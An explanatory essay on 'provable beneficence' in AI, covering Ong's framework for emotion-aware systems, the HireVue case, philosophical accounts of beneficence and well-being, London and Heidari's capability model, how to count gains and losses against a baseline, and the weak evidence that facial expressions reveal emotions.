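# Provable beneficence in AI: what it would take to show that a system benefits the people it affects

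## What is provable beneficence, and where does the idea come from?

Provable beneficence is the principle that the developer of an AI system must show, as far as it can, that the system does more good than harm to the people it affects. The psychologist Desmond Ong, then at the National University of Singapore, named the principle in *An Ethical Framework for Guiding the Development of Affectively-Aware Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a paper on software that recognises people's emotions. The principle combines the old moral duty to do good to others with a demand for evidence, so good intentions alone do not satisfy it.

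A useful first case is HireVue, a Salt Lake City company whose software records job applicants answering a fixed set of questions and can then score them. By early 2021 it had hosted more than 19 million video interviews for over 700 customers, according to Maurer (2021), in *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*. Until March 2020, the scoring used applicants' faces as well as their words. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US nonprofit, complained to the Federal Trade Commission about HireVue in 2019. According to EPIC's *In re HireVue*, the company claimed to collect data on candidates' "emotions", among many other things, and fed the data into secret algorithms that determined each candidate's "employability".

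HireVue had tested its face-reading feature, but the results would have been a weak defense of it. The company's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga (2021), in *Industry leadership*, described the goal of its models as correlating an interview with how the applicant would perform in the job. Zuloaga told Kahn (2021), in *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*, that nonverbal data added about 0.25% to a model's predictive power in most cases, and 4% for jobs with a lot of customer contact. HireVue concluded that this was not worth the worry about bias. It also hired an outside auditor, which examined one assessment for early-career candidates and found that it worked as advertised on fairness.

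Both exercises were worth doing, but neither examined how applicants fared. Software can predict job performance well, treat groups evenly, and still leave applicants no better off than they would have been with a recruiter. To show a benefit to applicants, HireVue would have needed to know whether they found work that suited them, how many capable people the software turned away, how much stress and loss of privacy the process caused, and how all this compared with ordinary hiring. Newer products raise the same difficulty. *Companies are screening job candidates with AI. Does it work?* (Melancon, 2026) reports on a study of interviews that an AI conducts by itself. These interviews save time and money, but they change how candidates behave, and the AI cannot tell when candidates exaggerate. The savings go to the employer, at least at first.

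The EU's AI Act bans systems that infer emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* extend "workplace" to candidates during hiring, so developers can no longer argue for emotion-reading in recruitment. The guidelines do not bind the courts, according to the Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025). One reason for the ban is doubt about whether the science works at all.

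### Ong's framework

Ong begins by distinguishing four parties. The Emoter is the person whose emotions the system reads, and who may not know it is there. The Operator (the employer, in the interview case) deploys the system and makes decisions with its output. The Developer designs, trains and maintains the system, and is often the only party able to modify it. The Regulator is not part of the interaction but is responsible for citizens' welfare. One body can fill two roles, as when a company builds its own tool, or when a government both runs and regulates a surveillance system. Ong separates the parties because, if nobody has settled which duties belong to the Developer and which to the Operator, each can blame the other when something goes wrong.

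The framework then has two "pillars". Provable Beneficence falls mainly to the Developer and Responsible Stewardship mainly to the Operator.

In Ong's first pillar, beneficence means that "the benefit to the Emoter must outweigh the costs to the Emoter" and that the Developer must minimize those costs. *Provable* beneficence also requires the Developer to guarantee, "to the best of the Developer's ability", that the system helps people and "does no harm".

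Under this wording, only the Emoter's benefits and costs count, so an employer's savings cannot make up for an applicant's loss. The Developer guarantees only its effort, since it can do its best and still be wrong. The two steps also conflict somewhat, because a rule that benefits must exceed costs permits some harm, while "does no harm", read literally, permits none. The demand to minimise costs suggests that Ong means to allow some harm, though the paper leaves this unclear.

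The pillar has four sub-principles. Scientific validity means the system's inferences reflect the emotions it is supposed to measure. Bias minimization means the Developer works to prevent unfair treatment of particular groups. Generalizability means the system stays accurate for people and in settings outside its training data. Transparency and accountability mean the Developer discloses how it built the system, what data it used, and what limitations the system has.

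All four sub-principles bear on whether an Operator can trust the system's output. Ong calls credible predictions "a necessary pre-requisite" for beneficence. A system that misreads people can hardly help them except by luck. Ong adds that any application also needs an analysis of its potential benefits, which depends on the use and on the Operator, but none of the four sub-principles covers that analysis. A Developer could therefore satisfy all four and still have no evidence that any Emoter was better off.

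The other pillar, Responsible Stewardship, supplies part of what is missing, and it also has four parts. The Operator must keep to a purpose specified in advance; Ong's example of a breach is a bank that reads customers' faces to improve its service and later uses the same data to judge their creditworthiness. It must respect privacy, consent and people's ownership of their data. It must train its staff and keep the system working properly. Most importantly here, it must keep checking the intended effects against the actual outcomes. Ong remarks that Operators will be tempted to "trust" that the AI is working, because surveying the people concerned costs money. A school might install software that detects engagement in order to improve its teaching. If individual teachers then used it to penalise inattentive pupils, some of whom have attention deficits or trouble at home, laboratory tests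 of the software would not reveal it.

The division of labour is sensible but awkward, because the Developer must prove benefit while the Operator holds most of the evidence. Ong provides a remedy for generalizability, in which the Operator supplies data from its own population, the Developer retrains and evaluates the system on it, and the Operator demands proof of validity during contract negotiations. Ong describes no such exchange for outcomes. Under the framework, an employer would have a duty to notice if its interview software was harming applicants, but no stated duty to tell the Developer.

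Hiring also raises a hard question that Ong concedes the framework leaves open, which is how to weigh risks to the Emoter against benefits to the Operator. Their interests diverge because the reading may be used "against" the applicant. Under the strict definition there is nothing to weigh, since the employer's benefit does not count. In NUS Computing's *An AI that can read your emotions?* (2022), however, an article about the framework from Ong's own department, the benefits must outweigh the costs "to those who use it", which in an interview means the employer.

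### The older duty

Moral philosophers discussed beneficence long before anyone applied the idea to software. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics* distinguishes beneficence, which concerns actions and rules that aim at the good of others, from benevolence, the character trait of being disposed to help others. Beneficence also differs from non-maleficence, the duty not to cause harm, because a company can avoid harming anyone without benefiting anyone.

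Philosophers have long disagreed about how much beneficence morality requires. John Stuart Mill treated it as close to the whole of ethics, since he thought an action is right if no alternative would produce a better balance of happiness over unhappiness. Immanuel Kant held that everyone has a duty to help others according to their means. Bernard Gert thought we have a general duty to avoid causing harm but not to do good, though he accepted that particular roles, such as a doctor's, carry duties of beneficence. Even on Gert's view, AI developers could have such a duty if building a system that makes decisions about other people is a role of that kind, but that needs its own argument.

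The version of the duty closest to Ong's comes from research on human beings. In 1974 the US Congress set up a national commission to identify the ethical principles that should govern such research. The commission's Belmont Report of April 1979, which the US Department of Health and Human Services publishes online as *Read the Belmont Report*, named three principles: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. The commission noted that people often take beneficence to mean kindness beyond what duty requires, but used the term in a stronger sense, to mean an obligation. It expressed that obligation as two rules: do not harm, and "maximize possible benefits and minimize possible harms." Ong's definition contains the same two ideas, with the same tension between them.

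The commission acknowledged that strain, observing that even avoiding harm requires learning what is harmful, which may expose people to risk. To weigh risks against benefits, it said, reviewers should first establish whether the assumptions behind the research are valid, then distinguish the nature, probability and magnitude of the risks, and systematically consider other ways of obtaining the benefits. They could rarely do this with numbers, but should aim for an analysis that was not arbitrary. The research subject's own risks and benefits "will normally carry special weight", although benefits to others could sometimes be enough to justify a risk if the subject's rights were protected. Ong is stricter and counts only the risks and benefits to the Emoter.

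In the same year, the philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress published *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, which became a standard text for medicine. Beauchamp is also on the staff list in the *Belmont Report*. *Introducing ELLIPS* (2024), a paper on inferring psychiatric conditions from language, points out that the commission's single principle of beneficence combines two of Beauchamp and Childress's four principles, beneficence and non-maleficence. The other two are autonomy and justice.

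According to *Human participants in AI research* (2023), people sometimes reduce beneficence to whether the benefits outweigh the risks. Ong's first step takes this form. This comparison leaves out the commission's careful procedure, especially the search for alternatives.

### Beneficence in AI guidelines

The medical principles reached AI during a rush of guideline-writing in the late 2010s. Floridi and Cowls (2019), in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, compared six prominent documents containing 47 principles, and found that the four from bioethics plus a fifth, "explicability", covered them all. Explicability means that people should be able to understand how a system works and know who is responsible for it. One of their reasons for adding it, which anticipates Ong, was that for AI to be beneficent, we must be able to understand the good or harm it is actually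 doing.

They found beneficence easy to spot in the documents, but its meaning ranged from the "common good" to the well-being of all sentient creatures. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) found the same vagueness in a larger survey of 84 sets of AI guidelines. Beneficence appeared in 41 of them, compared with 73 for transparency and 60 for non-maleficence. The guidelines often mentioned promoting good but rarely defined it, and they disagreed on who should benefit. Private companies tended to name their customers, while other issuers named "everyone", "humanity", society or the planet.

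Jobin and colleagues attribute the greater attention to harm partly to negativity bias, the human tendency to give more weight to bad things. Part of the reason may be simpler, since a privacy breach is easier to define than a good life. They also found a few ideas for demonstrating benefit, including new measures of well-being and, in one case, proof through customer demand. Customer demand fails as proof in the interview case, because it would show only that employers like the software.

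Later work suggests little has changed. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) compared ethical guidelines with model cards, the short documents in which developers describe their models, and found that guidelines still rarely discuss how a developer ensures a positive effect on society's well-being. One model card touched on the subject when it discussed the role of permissive licences in widening access to AI.

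In emotion AI, beneficence is now the first of six principles in The Hume Initiative's *Ethical Guidelines for Empathic AI*. Ong sits on the ethics committee behind them, according to The Hume Initiative's *An initiative to steer the future of AI*. The guidelines support a use only where the benefits "substantially outweigh the potential costs", a stricter standard than Ong's, and they recommend measuring well-being. But the initiative itself decides which uses meet that standard. An expert panel's judgement is better than a marketing claim, but it still falls short of showing that a particular product is beneficial.

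### What "proof" can mean

The word "provable" covers at least three different demands, and arguments about AI often slide from one to another.

In science and in ordinary life, proof is evidence good enough to act on. It comes in degrees, and new evidence can overturn it. Ong uses the word in this sense. The paper's examples of how to establish validity include peer review, outside audits, accreditation, randomised trials and tests on new data, and none of these yields certainty.

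In law, the standard of proof sets how convincing the evidence has to be, such as "more likely than not" in many civil cases and "beyond reasonable doubt" in criminal ones. The burden of proof determines who loses if the evidence is missing or inconclusive. If a rejected applicant has to prove that the interview software did harm, a lack of studies protects the developer, but if the developer has to prove benefit, the same lack counts against it.

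In mathematics, a proof is a chain of valid steps from stated assumptions to a conclusion, so anyone who accepts the assumptions must accept the conclusion. No theorem can settle whether the assumptions hold for a real applicant in front of a real camera. Some researchers hope for mathematical guarantees, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, with the idea of "provably beneficial AI". Ong's standard, "to the best of the Developer's ability", is weaker.

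Discussing evidence in the first sense requires a few more terms, which an imaginary interview tool can illustrate. *Accuracy* is how well a system's outputs match the facts or labels that someone tests them against. If trained raters mark each of 1,000 recorded answers as calm or nervous, and the tool agrees on 900, its accuracy against those labels is 90%, even if the raters misjudged the applicants. An *outcome* is what happens to affected people once the system is in use, such as whether they find a job, keep it and earn a living from it.

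A *baseline* is the alternative that the system is compared with. For the interview tool, it might be a recruiter watching the same videos, a written test, or no screening at all. The choice of baseline can determine whether the system appears beneficial, since software that does better than a tired recruiter may do worse than a written test.

A *randomised trial* assigns people or sites by chance to either the system or the baseline. An employer might randomly send half its applicants to the software and half to a recruiter, then compare how the two groups were faring a year later. Random assignment tends to even out skill, confidence and background between large groups, so the employer could attribute any difference too large for chance to explain to the software. It would have to follow the applicants it rejected as well as those it hired, because when the number of vacancies is fixed,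 offering a job to one applicant means turning down another.

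## What counts as a benefit, to whom, and compared with what?

A developer's claim that its interview software "benefits applicants" cannot be tested until the developer specifies what the benefit is, who receives it, and what would have happened to them without the software. Two research teams could study the same product, define these terms differently, and reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake.

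### The good

Philosophers use "well-being" to mean how well a life is going for the person living it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts theories of it into hedonism, desire theories and objective lists. The choice between these theories determines what a developer has to measure.

Hedonists think well-being consists in the balance of pleasure over pain. A developer who agreed would ask people how they felt, preferably for some weeks after they used the system, and could borrow questions from the OECD's survey modules on subjective well-being. The best-known objection comes from Robert Nozick, who imagined a machine that could give a person any experience, such as writing a great novel, while the person believed it was real. Many people say they would refuse to use it, which suggests that they care about what they do as well as how they feel.

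A more practical worry is that people adapt. The economist Amartya Sen pointed out that people in harsh circumstances may stop wanting what they can never expect to get. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach*, people who are objectively very sick may sincerely report good health. Similarly, an applicant who has grown used to being rejected may report little distress at another rejection.

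Desire theorists think a life goes better when the person gets what they want. Economists came to favour this view partly because pleasure is hard to measure and compare between people, whereas choices can be observed and the strength of a preference can be expressed in money. On this view, a developer would record what people choose or what they would pay for. But people can want things that do them no good. Derek Parfit imagined a free, always available drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving for itself every morning. Each dose satisfies a desire, yet nobody has a reason to start taking it. A desire theorist can reply that only desires about one's life as a whole count, or only those one would have if fully informed. Either reply makes the developer's task harder, because a log of clicks does not show what people want for their lives as a whole or what they would want if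 fully informed.

Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Critics call this élitist. The capability approach, which Sen pioneered and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed, is less open to this objection because it considers what people are able to do and be, and leaves them to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) gives the example of a citizen who has the right to vote but lives 200 kilometres from the polling station and has no transport. She lacks the capability to vote, whereas someone who lives next door to the polling station has it even if they stay at home.

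A developer who took this view would have to find out which options its system opened or closed, including the ones people turned down, as well as counting who has access. *CARE* (2026), a framework for measuring how AI health tools affect reproductive freedom, includes a tool's design among the factors that determine whether people can turn access into real ability. For example, a tool that answers only in formal English helps some users much less than others.

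### London and Heidari's model

*Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) uses the capability approach to build a formal model of how an AI system can help or wrong a person. The model also covers people who do not use the system, such as a job-seeker who does not know that software filtered out her application.

In the model, a person has resources *x* (money, information, perhaps an AI product), personal characteristics *c* (health, skills), and social conditions *s* (transport, local norms). She uses her resources in some way *f* to reach a bundle of "functionings" (things she does and is), *b* = *f*(*x*; *s*, *c*). The bundles she could reach make up her freedom, *Q*. Those that keep her above a minimum level on every basic capability, such as bodily health or control over her environment, make up her real freedom, *Q\**.

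The person also has considered values, *v*, which score each bundle separately on each of her goals in life. One bundle beats another only if it scores at least as high on every goal and higher on at least one. The bundles in *Q* that no other bundle beats form the set *M*, the best lives open to her. London and Heidari avoid a single scale of utility because it would imply that any part of a life can be traded for some amount of any other part.

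They then set two necessary conditions for an interaction to be morally permissible. A prime mark (′) indicates the person's situation afterwards.

- The basic-freedom condition: *Q\**′ must not be empty. The person must still have at least one way of living above all the minimums.
- The life-plan condition: for every *b* in *M*, there must be some *b*′ in *Q*′ with *v*(*b*′) ≥ *v*(*b*). Each of her best available lives must survive, or give way to one that is at least as good by her own values.

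A permissible system may still do no good. For *meaningful benefit*, London and Heidari offer two further conditions, either of which is sufficient.

- The system improves her real freedom: every bundle in *Q\** has a counterpart in *Q\**′ with at least as much basic capability, and at least one has a counterpart with more. Lifting someone over a minimum she could not reach before counts most.
- The system advances her life plans: every bundle in *M* has a counterpart in *Q*′ that is at least as good by her values, and at least one has a counterpart that is better.

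Suppose an applicant cares about her career and her family life, and her two best options score (6, 3) and (3, 7) on those goals. If interview software gets her a job that scores (7, 3) and leaves the family-centred option open, it meaningfully benefits her. Suppose instead that it gets her a job that scores (10, 3), but part-time employers also adopt it and it screens her out of the jobs that made the (3, 7) option possible. The total score of her best option rises from 10 to 13, but under the life-plan condition the software has wronged her, because no amount of career success replaces the family life she could have chosen.

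London and Heidari also define a weak benefit, which a system provides if it improves a person's options, judged by her everyday preferences. Their example is a smart speaker that plays music without the owner reaching for a phone. They consider this standard too low because almost any product meets it for somebody.

The model also helps explain several ways a system can wrong people while appearing to help them. One is paternalism, or interfering with someone for their own good, which is only sometimes justified. London and Heidari's example of justified paternalism is pulling a distracted friend off the wrong train. The friend would want this, does not know about the mistake, cannot learn of it in time, and suffers little from being pulled. Software that someone installs before a night of drinking to block messages they would regret can also be justified. Installing a monitor in an older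 relative's home is not justified if the relative values privacy more than safety.

Coercion involves force or a threat to make someone worse off, as when a job platform locks people out of vacancies unless they hand over sensitive data. Deception means steering someone's choice by controlling what they know, for instance by hiding how much a device records. Exploitation means steering someone's choice to seek a material gain for oneself or a third party. Domination is the broadest category and covers any power to make people serve someone else's goals regardless of their own.

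Measuring results alone would miss some of these wrongs. An applicant might get an excellent job through software that gave her false information about what it recorded. Within the model, too, something can be beneficial without being permitted. The unwanted monitor might improve the older person's real freedom by making all her options safer, but violate the life-plan condition by taking away her privacy.

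The model's weakness is that nobody can readily measure what it requires, including people's considered values and the options they never took up. London and Heidari do not intend developers to automate compliance with it, and they expect anyone who tries to face serious difficulties. Adaptation is also a problem. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* notes that the capability approach sometimes amounts to an account of fulfilled desires, which adaptation can distort. Someone who has learned to want little will have modest life plans, and a system can advance those while doing little for her. The minimums in *Q\** protect her only from the worst of this.

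### The Hume Initiative's measures

The Hume Initiative's *Guiding Principles* treats benefits as increases in well-being and costs as reductions in it. The Initiative's *Measuring Well-being* defines well-being as "the experience of living a good life" and ranks ways of measuring it. Current emotions and mental-health surveys are in the top tier, and life satisfaction is in the middle. User satisfaction is at the bottom because people may be satisfied with products that harm them, as smokers may be with tobacco. The Initiative recommends using several measures at once, so that a gain on one does not hide a loss on another, and running experiments before release to establish cause and effect. For a high-risk application with more than a million daily users, it recommends tracking at least four measures in at least 10,000 randomly sampled users every day and publishing the anonymised results.

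A product team could start on this approach next month, but not on London and Heidari's model. The two approaches would sometimes give different results. For example, a training course that opened up a demanding career might lower people's mood for a year but still advance their life plans, while a flattering chatbot might lift their mood but set those plans back.

The Initiative's scheme also has weaknesses. One of its top-tier measures is expressive behaviour, such as smiles, laughter and tone of voice. A developer could therefore use emotion-reading software to show that emotion-reading software is good for people, which is convincing only if the software reads emotions correctly. There is also a commercial interest, since Cowen's *Can AI Teach Itself to Improve Our Well-Being?* describes the Initiative as the companion nonprofit of Hume AI, which supplies developers with models of human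 expression. Finally, the Initiative wants benefits to outweigh costs for "other affected parties" as well as users, but its sampling rules cover only users and would leave out, for example, a passer-by filmed by a surveillance camera.

### The people

Even with an agreed measure of benefit, a developer has to decide whose lives to measure. Parikh (2025), in *A Model for the Capability Approach*, compares a public swimming pool with a new bus line. Both increase capability, but the pool does so for people who want to swim and cannot afford a pool at home, while the bus line does so for people who could then work in the nearby city. An AI system can also make some people better off and others worse off.

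In an invented case, an employer replaces its recruiters with interview software. Of 1,000 applicants, 900 gain 1 unit of well-being each, perhaps because the process is faster and more convenient. The other 100 lose 12 units each because the software misjudges them. The employer gains 500 units. Whether the software counts as beneficial depends on whose gains and losses are included and how they are combined.

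| Counting rule | Result | Does the software pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Add up everyone | 900 − 1,200 + 500 = +200 | Yes |
| Add up the applicants | 900 − 1,200 = −300 | No |
| Ask whether most applicants gain | 900 of 1,000 gain | Yes |
| Require that no applicant loses | 100 of 1,000 lose | No |

The software fails under Ong's wording, which counts only the Emoter's benefits and costs, because the applicants lose 300 units overall. It could pass only if "the Emoter" meant the typical applicant, but then a developer could ignore any harm to a minority, which hardly fits Ong's demand that developers minimise costs and bias. Closer cases are less clear because Ong does not specify whether the test applies to the group or to each person. If the unlucky applicants lost 8 units each instead of 12, the applicants as a group would gain 100 units, but 100 people would still be worse off.

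The Hume Initiative counts benefits and costs for "individuals and society at large", so the employer's gain might count. Even then, total gains of 1,400 against losses of 1,200 would probably not meet its requirement that benefits "substantially outweigh" costs. It also asks developers not to impose differential costs on any particular group, so the software would do worse if most of the 100 people shared an accent or a disability than if they had nothing in common.

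There is a serious case for letting one person's gain offset another's loss. John Stuart Mill's theory requires it because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on beneficence, he judged actions by adding up their effects on everyone concerned. Almost any change that helps many people leaves someone worse off, so a rule against all losses would block most improvements. In hiring, it would block practically all of them, since even when a fair test replaces a prejudiced recruiter, someone misses out on a job that the prejudice would have given them.

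The first objection is that the 100 applicants who lose get nothing in return. A dental patient who accepts pain now to have less pain later is the one who benefits, whereas here the benefits go to other people. The winners could in theory compensate the applicants, since the gains total 1,400 units and the losses 1,200. But the employer's gain of 500 would not cover the losses, and no employer is likely to ask successful applicants for the rest. If many employers buy the same software, the losses may also accumulate, because the same 100 people could lose every time they apply for a job.

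Adding up also assumes that one person's unit is worth the same as another's. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) proposes a weighted sum, *F* = Σ *ω*ᵢ*F*ᵢ, where *F*ᵢ is how well person *i* is flourishing and the weight *ω*ᵢ can reflect a concern for inequality. In the applicant example, the overall gain of 200 becomes a loss if the unlucky applicants' weight is more than about 1.17 times everyone else's. The gain is weak proof of benefit because such a modest preference for the people who lose can reverse it. Ruan and colleagues also want safeguards that no total can override, so that an average cannot hide an unacceptable loss to one group.

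A sensible compromise is to let gains to others outweigh small losses, but never losses that push someone below a set minimum. London and Heidari's basic-freedom condition provides such a minimum. It would not settle the applicant example by itself, because losing 12 units may or may not push someone below the minimum, and London and Heidari leave open how to rank different people's claims.

Public surveillance, Ong's other hard case, differs from hiring because the people under the cameras belong to the society the cameras are supposed to protect, so they receive at least some of the benefit. The harms fall unevenly, however, and a person wrongly flagged as dangerous loses far more than everyone else gains. A government that both runs and regulates the cameras also has conflicting aims, since it wants more data but should protect people's privacy. Ong leaves the balance to a society-wide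 discussion of what citizens will tolerate for safety, and expects the answer to vary between societies and over time. That is reasonable, but it means the strict definition does not decide the case. A majority that feels safer may also accept a good deal of harm to the people the system flags.

### The baseline

Suppose that people with mild depression improve by 2 points on a symptom scale over two months without any help, by 4 points with a chatbot, and by 7 with a counsellor. In a town with no counsellor, the chatbot adds 2 points of improvement, but in a town where it replaces the counsellor, people improve by 3 points less than they would have. The same software therefore benefits people only in the first town.

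A developer that compared patients only with their earlier selves would report a gain of 4 points in either town, because it would credit the chatbot with recovery that would have happened anyway. Ruan and colleagues' "Return on Flourishing" is also a before-and-after measure unless someone adds a comparison group. Its formula, (*F*ₜ₊₁ − *F*ₜ)/*C*ₜ, divides the change in flourishing from one period to the next by the resources invested. Ruan and colleagues nevertheless say it measures a system's counterfactual contribution, meaning the difference the system makes compared with what would otherwise have happened.

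London and Heidari's conditions also contain a baseline, since they compare a person's options before and after an interaction. Unless the job already counted as one of her options, a capable applicant whom the software wrongly rejects is no worse off than she was the day before she applied, so under their model she has not been harmed. But if a recruiter would have hired her, she lost the job because of the software.

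A trial that compares only versions of a chatbot can show which version is better for people, but not whether any version is better than none. Ruan and colleagues describe a randomised trial of this kind, which assigned people to different ways of interacting with a chatbot, such as text or voice, and had no group without one. They also cite an experiment that did include a group without AI, but its main reported results compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one.

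The fairest baseline is usually what the affected people would have had without the system. Mill's test, which compares an action with every alternative, can be too strict when nobody will pay for the best one. Suppose the budget in the depression example covers either a counsellor for 100 people or a chatbot for 1,000. Compared with no help, the counsellor adds 5 points per person, or 500 in total, and the chatbot adds 2 points per person, or 2,000 in total. The chatbot now looks much better overall, but the 100 people who would have seen the counsellor still lose 3 points each, which again raises the question of whether other people's gains can offset their losses.

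Operators can also change the baseline. A health service that closes its counselling department can truthfully say a year later that its chatbot is better than nothing. To prevent this, somebody has to record the baseline before the old service closes.

### Who decides?

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), written partly by staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, asks who has the standing to define flourishing: individuals, communities, AI companies, democratic institutions, or some combination. It does not settle on one answer, but it distinguishes guidance that a user has authorised from goals that someone else imposes. It also argues that no measure can be neutral, because people disagree about what a good life is, and it prefers many centres of oversight to a single one.

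The objection that any fixed measure imposes the developer's values has some force. Ruan and colleagues include spiritual well-being among their six dimensions of flourishing, and describe a benchmark that scores AI models' answers on faith, among other things. An atheist may see no reason to mark a model down for being weak on faith, while a religious community may find a benchmark that omits faith badly incomplete. Nussbaum drew up a list of ten central capabilities, but according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics*, Sen thinks that no list is complete and that all should stay open to revision.

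Still, measuring an outcome does not force it on people. Someone can have firm views about what makes a life go well and still oppose interfering with anyone's choices. An employer that checks whether rejected applicants found work elsewhere, for example, does not compel them to work. The objection is more serious when a developer trains a system to maximise the measure, because the system may then steer people towards that outcome. A developer can't avoid the problem by measuring nothing, because the Operator will still judge the software by some measure, which in hiring is likely to be time and money saved.

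The Hume Initiative regards affected people as the best judges of their own well-being, and would deploy these systems only with their informed consent. That is a good rule for many products, but it is weak in the cases that matter most here because, as Ong points out, people often cannot opt out of AI-assisted hiring or public surveillance. People who have adapted to bad treatment may also accept too little. Outside bodies can help, although early efforts were modest. *IEEE 7010* (2020), an article by members of the group that wrote what they believed was the first industry standard on AI and well-being, offered the standard only as initial guidance.

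A workable division of labour would let affected people help choose the outcomes, have public authorities set the minimums, and require the developer to state its measure, population and baseline before it collects any data. The developer should then publish the results for each group as well as the total. In the applicant example, readers given only the total of +200 would have to accept the developer's value judgements as well as its arithmetic. They could apply a different rule if they also knew that 900 people gained 1 each, 100 lost 12 each and the employer gained 500.

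## What do the four sub-principles ask a developer to show?

Ong wants the Developer to show that a system's output is credible before anyone measures whether the system improves people's lives. Each of the four sub-principles is a claim that someone could check, but meeting all four would not show that the system benefits anyone. Emotion recognition is hard to check because nobody can look up what a person really felt, so much of the dispute is about what developers should compare their software's answers with.

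### Scientific validity

A system can lack validity because its developers measured the wrong thing. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from criminal justice. Courts want to know which defendants will reoffend, but developers often train their models on records of who was re-arrested. Arrest rates differ by race even for crimes that racial groups commit at similar rates, so a model can predict re-arrest well but reoffending badly. Such a model lacks what social scientists call construct validity.

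Emotion software has the same problem, and its developers also have to decide which emotion they mean. Mohammad (2021), in *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis*, distinguishes what a writer, Sara, feels when she writes a tweet, what she is trying to convey, and what a reader, Li, thinks she feels, all of which can differ. If a developer's labels come from readers like Li, a high score shows that the software agrees with those readers about what Sara feels.

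Software that reads emotions from faces must first detect movements, such as a lowered brow, and then infer an emotion from them, such as anger. Researchers can check the first step against the Facial Action Coding System, a catalogue of visible facial movements that trained coders mark in photographs and video. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reports that automated systems agree with expert coders more than 90% of the time when the faces are posed, well lit and seen from the front. This accuracy in detecting movements is no evidence that the software infers emotions correctly.

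Barrett and colleagues' review is about the second step. For six emotions (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise), they asked how often people make the expected face when they have the emotion (reliability) and how rarely they make it otherwise (specificity). An inference from face to feeling needs both. The largest meta-analysis they cite covered 76 studies and 4,487 people. On average, the expected face appeared in 22% of emotional episodes, with averages for single emotions ranging from 11% to 35%. The correlation between the intensity of the face and a measure of the emotion was 0.31. There was no overall figure for specificity because most studies did not report how often people made the face without having the emotion.

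In one field study, only 8 of 55 judo fighters who had just won their matches produced a Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes. All 8 were interacting with someone at the time. Psychologists have long treated this smile as a sign of real happiness.

Older research seemed to support the idea that faces reveal emotions, largely because of how the experimenters asked the question. Barrett (2022), in *Context Reconsidered*, describes a major meta-analysis in which 95% of the studies had participants choose from a short list of options. People in Western countries picked the expected answer about 85% of the time, and people in cultures less similar to the United States about 72%. But someone who must choose from six emotion words to describe a scowl cannot answer "confusion" or "gastric discomfort". When people can answer freely, their answers vary widely.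 Barrett also shows a cropped photograph of Serena Williams in which she seems to be screaming in terror, though she had just beaten her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open.

### A perfect scowl detector

Suppose a company's camera records 10,000 moments at its service counter, and customers are angry in 500 (5%) of them. Customers scowl in 25% of the angry moments and in 5% of the others. The company's software detects scowls without error and reports each one as anger.

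It raises 125 alarms in angry moments (25% of 500) and 475 in other moments (5% of 9,500). Of its 600 alarms, 125 are right, or about 21%. It also misses 375 of the 500 angry moments. In symbols, with *A* for anger and *S* for a scowl,

P(*A*|*S*) = P(*S*|*A*)P(*A*) / [P(*S*|*A*)P(*A*) + P(*S*|not *A*)P(not *A*)] = 0.0125 / (0.0125 + 0.0475) ≈ 0.21.

Both 5% figures are assumptions. The 25% comes from Barrett. The Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report* quotes her as saying that people scowl when angry "approximately 25% of the time". That is close to the review's average of 22% for all six emotions and well inside its range. The table varies the assumptions, and its second and third rows use the ends of that range.

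| Moments that are angry | Scowls when angry | Scowls otherwise | Alarms | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25% | 5% | 600 | 125 (21%) |
| 5% | 11% | 5% | 530 | 55 (10%) |
| 5% | 35% | 5% | 650 | 175 (27%) |
| 5% | 25% | 1% | 220 | 125 (57%) |
| 50% | 25% | 5% | 1,500 | 1,250 (83%) |

How often people scowl without being angry matters a great deal, but researchers have mostly failed to report it. The last row shows how a test can make the software look more accurate than it would be in use. If a developer builds a test set in which half the clips show angry people, 83% of the alarms will be right, but with the same software only 21% of the alarms at the counter would be right.

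Overall accuracy is no better a guide. In the original example, the software is right about 9,150 of the 10,000 moments, so the developer could truthfully advertise 91.5% accuracy, but a program that never reported anger would be 95% accurate.

The scowl raises the chance of anger from 5% to 21%. That might justify sending staff to ask whether the customer needs help, but it would not justify rejecting a job applicant.

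### The reply from Cowen, Keltner and colleagues

Alan Cowen, Disa Sauter, Jessica Tracy and Dacher Keltner replied to the review with *Mapping the Passions*, in the same journal. They argued that testing six emotions with one standard face each does not test what faces can reveal in general. In their view, people express dozens of emotions through blends of face, body and voice, such as the smile of embarrassment or the posture of triumph, and researchers need large datasets and machine learning to map them. Cowen later founded Hume AI, so he has a commercial as well as a scientific interest in the question.

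A later study from this group, *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, analysed 45,231 facial reactions to 2,185 videos, mostly from North America, Europe and Japan. Participants' reports of their own experience varied along 21 dimensions, and their facial movements predicted at least 12 of them. This is better evidence than posed photographs, because the researchers compared spontaneous movements with what people said they felt. But the study also found "massive individual differences" in experience, and a real pattern across 45,000 reactions may still be too weak to show what one person feels.

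The number of dimensions is also disputed. *Investigating the Structure of Emotion* uses Cowen and Keltner's earlier work with the same 2,185 videos to show how a researcher's methods shape the result. Participants in that work described their feelings by choosing from 34 categories the researchers had drawn up in advance, and critics have suggested that the statistical method favours finding those categories again.

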